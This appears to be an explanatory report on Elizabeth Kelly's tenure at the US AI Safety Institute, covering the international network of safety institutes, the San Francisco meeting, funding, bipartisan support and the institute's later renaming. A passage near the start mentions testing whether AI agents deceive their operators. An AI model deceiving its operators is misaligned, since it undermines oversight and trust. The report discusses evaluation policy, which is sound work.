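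Kelly had praised a bill by Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young that would have given her institute a permanent basis in law. Cantwell later changed her position on testing. Earlier in 2026 she was still co-sponsoring a Young bill for voluntary testing standards, but in October she proposed that NIST set safety standards for frontier models, with continuous testing by government and outside groups and independent audits to confirm that developers comply. A committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers might be better placed to study whether AI agents deceive their operators. Kelly had made much the same argument for government expertise, but Cantwell's plan could carry civil or criminal penalties.

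Another bipartisan group in the House published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

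## Her claims of international and bipartisan support

Kelly couldn't order developers to do anything, so her institute depended heavily on goodwill. She told audiences that it had plenty, because other governments were founding similar institutes and wanted to cooperate, and both American parties wanted protection from AI's dangers.

International cooperation became formal at the AI summit in Seoul on May 21–22, 2024, where ten countries and the European Union signed a statement that they intended their safety institutes to work together, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Kelly attended, but it was Raimondo who announced a network for this purpose. Italy and Germany signed the statement but did not become members of the network, and Kenya took the last place in the initial group, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

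### Why Kelly wanted a network

When Kelly explained the network to Allen in July, she began by saying that it was wasteful for several small institutes to do the same work. She said Canadian researchers were studying how to reduce risks and Singapore was working on ways to detect and authenticate synthetic content. In August she also cited Britain's collection of tests. Each institute could build on the others' research and spend its own money elsewhere.

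She also wanted countries to test models in the same way. Allen asked her to imagine a safety score on which the European Union required a ten and the United States only a five. Governments could accept that difference if they measured the score in the same way, but otherwise an American company would need a separate compliance department for each market. Kelly agreed that alignment was "one of the outcomes that we want to see". The United States had a commercial interest in this, since the EU was writing binding rules for frontier models and American companies made nearly all of those models. CSIS argued that the network would let the US government talk directly to the officials drafting the rules.

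Her third reason was that she wanted the staff who tested models to work out the details of commitments that leaders and ministers had made at the British summit in 2023 and again in Seoul. She told CSIS that the network would "bring the nerds together", and in December she told Reuters that the first meeting had been about "getting the nerds in the room".

Allen asked Kelly whether she had a precedent in mind, such as the international bodies for atomic energy or civil aviation. She said she had talked to people who ran existing organizations and had concluded that the network should be decentralized and nimble. The decentralized structure made it easy for governments to join but also meant that nobody could make a member adopt a shared test.

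### The San Francisco meeting

The network first met on November 20–21, 2024, at a former officers' club in San Francisco's Presidio. The Commerce and State departments hosted the meeting together. The members were nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Commission, acting for the EU, though Reuters later referred to ten member countries.

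Kelly's institute became the network's first chair, and Reuters described her as presiding over the meeting. She told the participants that working closely with other countries was "one of the most important actions we can take" for both safety and innovation, according to Government Technology's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*. In her keynote, TIME reported, Raimondo said that developers couldn't release models that would endanger people and that AI should serve people, "not the other way around". She also said that the United States was obliged to lead on safety because the greatest AI companies were American.

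The working sessions covered synthetic content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessments for advanced systems. According to NIST's fact sheet for the meeting, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Few people would object to these qualities, and the members had yet to settle how to put them into practice.

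The hosts also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, including ways to prevent fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse imagery. The pledges came from several places:

| Contributor | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | about $1.4 million a year |
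| AI Safety Fund, backed by developers and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

These add up to about $11.3 million counting one year of the Korean money, or $16.7 million counting all four. The American share also covered AI training and deployment in countries that received US aid, so it was not reserved for the subject. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, so some of that money may never have reached researchers.

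The most useful result was probably the first joint test, in which technical staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta lets anyone download. Kelly had suggested in July that open models would suit joint testing. The staff tested the model's general academic knowledge, abilities in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucinations, errors a model makes when it departs from a text it has been given. They found that small differences in method and in how engineers had optimized the model to run could affect the results.

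That finding supports Kelly's case for shared methods. If friendly institutes can get different results from testing the same model, one country can't learn much from another's score. However, the pilot covered fairly harmless subjects. The staff did not check whether the model could help someone build a weapon, the kind of risk that worried Kelly most.

### Leaving China out

Tammy Haddad brought up China in her questions in August, and the audience laughed. Kelly said she was focused on countries that had safety institutes and were "really trying to advance this work". She then praised an "incredibly productive dialogue" with China in Geneva and deferred to the State Department on the rest.

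Kenya and Australia were founding members, although CSIS noted that neither had clearly said whether it would set up a safety institute, so having one can't have been the test for membership. Kelly came closer to the actual criterion when she spoke of "trusted allies and partners" at CSIS and of "like-minded" ones to TIME.

Caution made sense because testers who share detailed findings may have to explain how they got a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and a hostile government could use those instructions. A small group with similar aims can also agree faster. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, made the more political argument, in a video for the San Francisco meeting, that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road".

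But Kelly had told CSIS that AI development doesn't stop at borders. On the day the network first met, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that, according to TIME, was thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1, which was designed to reason at length before answering. A network without China could agree on how to test such models but had no obvious way to get them before release. The case for excluding China is also much weaker for work like the Llama exercise, which involved few secrets. Partial participation was possible, since Britain and South Korea had invited China to the ministers' sessions of their summits while keeping it out of the leaders' sessions.

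In September 2026 the US government announced a separate AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

### "Fundamentally bipartisan"

Kelly usually claimed bipartisan support when someone asked what Donald Trump would do to her institute. In August 2024 she told POLITICO that there were "parts of AI safety that are truly bipartisan". In September she told TIME that the science of AI safety was "a fundamentally bipartisan issue", and she used almost the same words at the Reuters conference in December, after Trump had won the election.

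The August version was more careful and fits her reasons better. Both times she explained the agreement by saying everyone wanted to protect national security and public safety. She didn't mention bias or privacy, although her broad definition of safety included them. Politicians who agree on keeping terrorists from building weapons may still disagree about how an AI system should treat job applicants.

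Her best evidence of bipartisan support was the authorization bill by Senators Young, a Republican, and Cantwell, a Democrat, which had recently passed out of committee when she spoke in August. She also told Axios, in *AI's global safety dance*, that members of both parties had voted to fund the institute. This is weaker evidence, because lawmakers normally approve such a small sum as part of a huge spending bill, and most of them probably gave it little thought.

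Young also sent a video to San Francisco, saying that "global collaboration is essential". Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the developers that signed a letter in October asking Congress to authorize the institute before the end of the year. Some history also supported Kelly's claim of bipartisan support. Trump had signed an order on "trustworthy" AI in government late in his first term, and O'Brien and Ortutay reported that those policies carried over into the Biden administration. Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis told them she saw no reason to expect "a 180" in the institute's work.

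Some public signs also cast doubt on bipartisan support. Trump's platform accused Biden's order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump's transition team didn't answer O'Brien and Ortutay's questions about the institute. Raimondo told the San Francisco audience that the room was "bigger than politics", which suggests that some people doubted it.

Members of both parties also wanted to beat China, which could weaken their support for safety testing. The day before the San Francisco meeting, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI that could match or surpass people at every mental task. A politician could support both safety testing and this program, but might drop the testing if it seemed to cause delays. Democrats also did not always favor stronger safety rules. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, had vetoed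 a bill that year that would have required some testing of the largest models.

### Ten million dollars

Kelly was less consistent about money. On August 12 she told Washington AI Network that legal authorization and more funding would let the institute fulfill all its ambitions. She said the president had asked for "far, far more" than Congress had provided. The request for fiscal year 2025 included an extra $47.7 million for the institute and related AI research, standards and testing. Britain's institute already had about $65 million a year.

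Three weeks later, after reports of mold, leaks and pests in NIST's buildings, TIME asked whether she had what she needed. She replied that the institute "absolutely" had enough to carry out its duties under Biden's order. Her two statements are compatible, because the order gave the institute a limited list of duties, while her ambitions included a wider range of harms and more basic research. She also told TIME that Congress could do more. Still, a casual reader would think the institute had enough money.

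In the same interview, Kelly recalled senators from both parties telling her, "we gave you 10 million, but it should have been 100 million". She offered this as proof of bipartisan support, but she named no senators, so her account is hard to check. The remark also suggests that the institute was badly underfunded. Congress did not follow through, and the budget was still $10 million in 2026.

### The institute after Kelly

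The Young–Cantwell bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Trump repealed Biden's order the same month, which left the institute without its assignments, and no law authorized it. That June, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name.

The center has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, held the job for four days in the spring of 2026, Axios reported. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The center still had no permanent director in early November.

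By then it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump wants people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and his officials have eagerly adopted the term. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter's terminology during a nationwide halt to flights.

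Government policy moved back towards Kelly's approach. Axios called the government's new testing agreements of May 2026 "a sharp change" from the administration's earlier emphasis on innovation without guardrails. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described Trump's June order on early government access to new models as a major reversal. The approach also remained voluntary. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the White House presented an accord with them in September. Kelly had taken much the same position in 2024.

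So her August claim has held up fairly well. A Republican administration that began by dismissing worries about safety now wants to test AI for threats to national security. But agreement on that aim didn't bring the institute a law, more money or stable leadership. More powerful models and alarming incidents may also have done more to change minds in the White House than any consensus in 2024.

Its independence is less secure too. Kelly had told TIME that the institute was well placed to continue because it belonged to NIST, with its long scientific record. In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this could lead the center to soften its findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it influence and perhaps money.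 Those benefits would depend on the president's continued interest, whereas Kelly had asked Congress to make the institute permanent.

### The network after San Francisco

Some participants in San Francisco had feared that Trump would pull the United States out of joint work on AI, as he had left agreements on climate and nuclear weapons in his first term. He did not withdraw from the network, and CAISI hosted its members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference.

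The United States did give up its leading role at the San Diego meeting, where Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The group also became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so "safety" disappeared from this name as well. The British announcement kept Kelly's reasoning almost intact, saying that public trust is key to adoption, which in turn leads to new innovations. By contrast, NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement. Kelly had also talked about American leadership, though usually more diplomatically.

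The ten members were still the same in 2026, when they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. It also explains how to make results comparable, a problem the Llama exercise had exposed, and covers the settings used to run a model and the criteria for scoring its answers.

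The guide is close to what Kelly had described to CSIS two years earlier, and it draws on work by NIST. The guide is only advice, and a government can belong to the network without accepting another member's test results. Members have also published their own advice. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods but advised evaluators to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. The network plans to work next on the abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human supervision.
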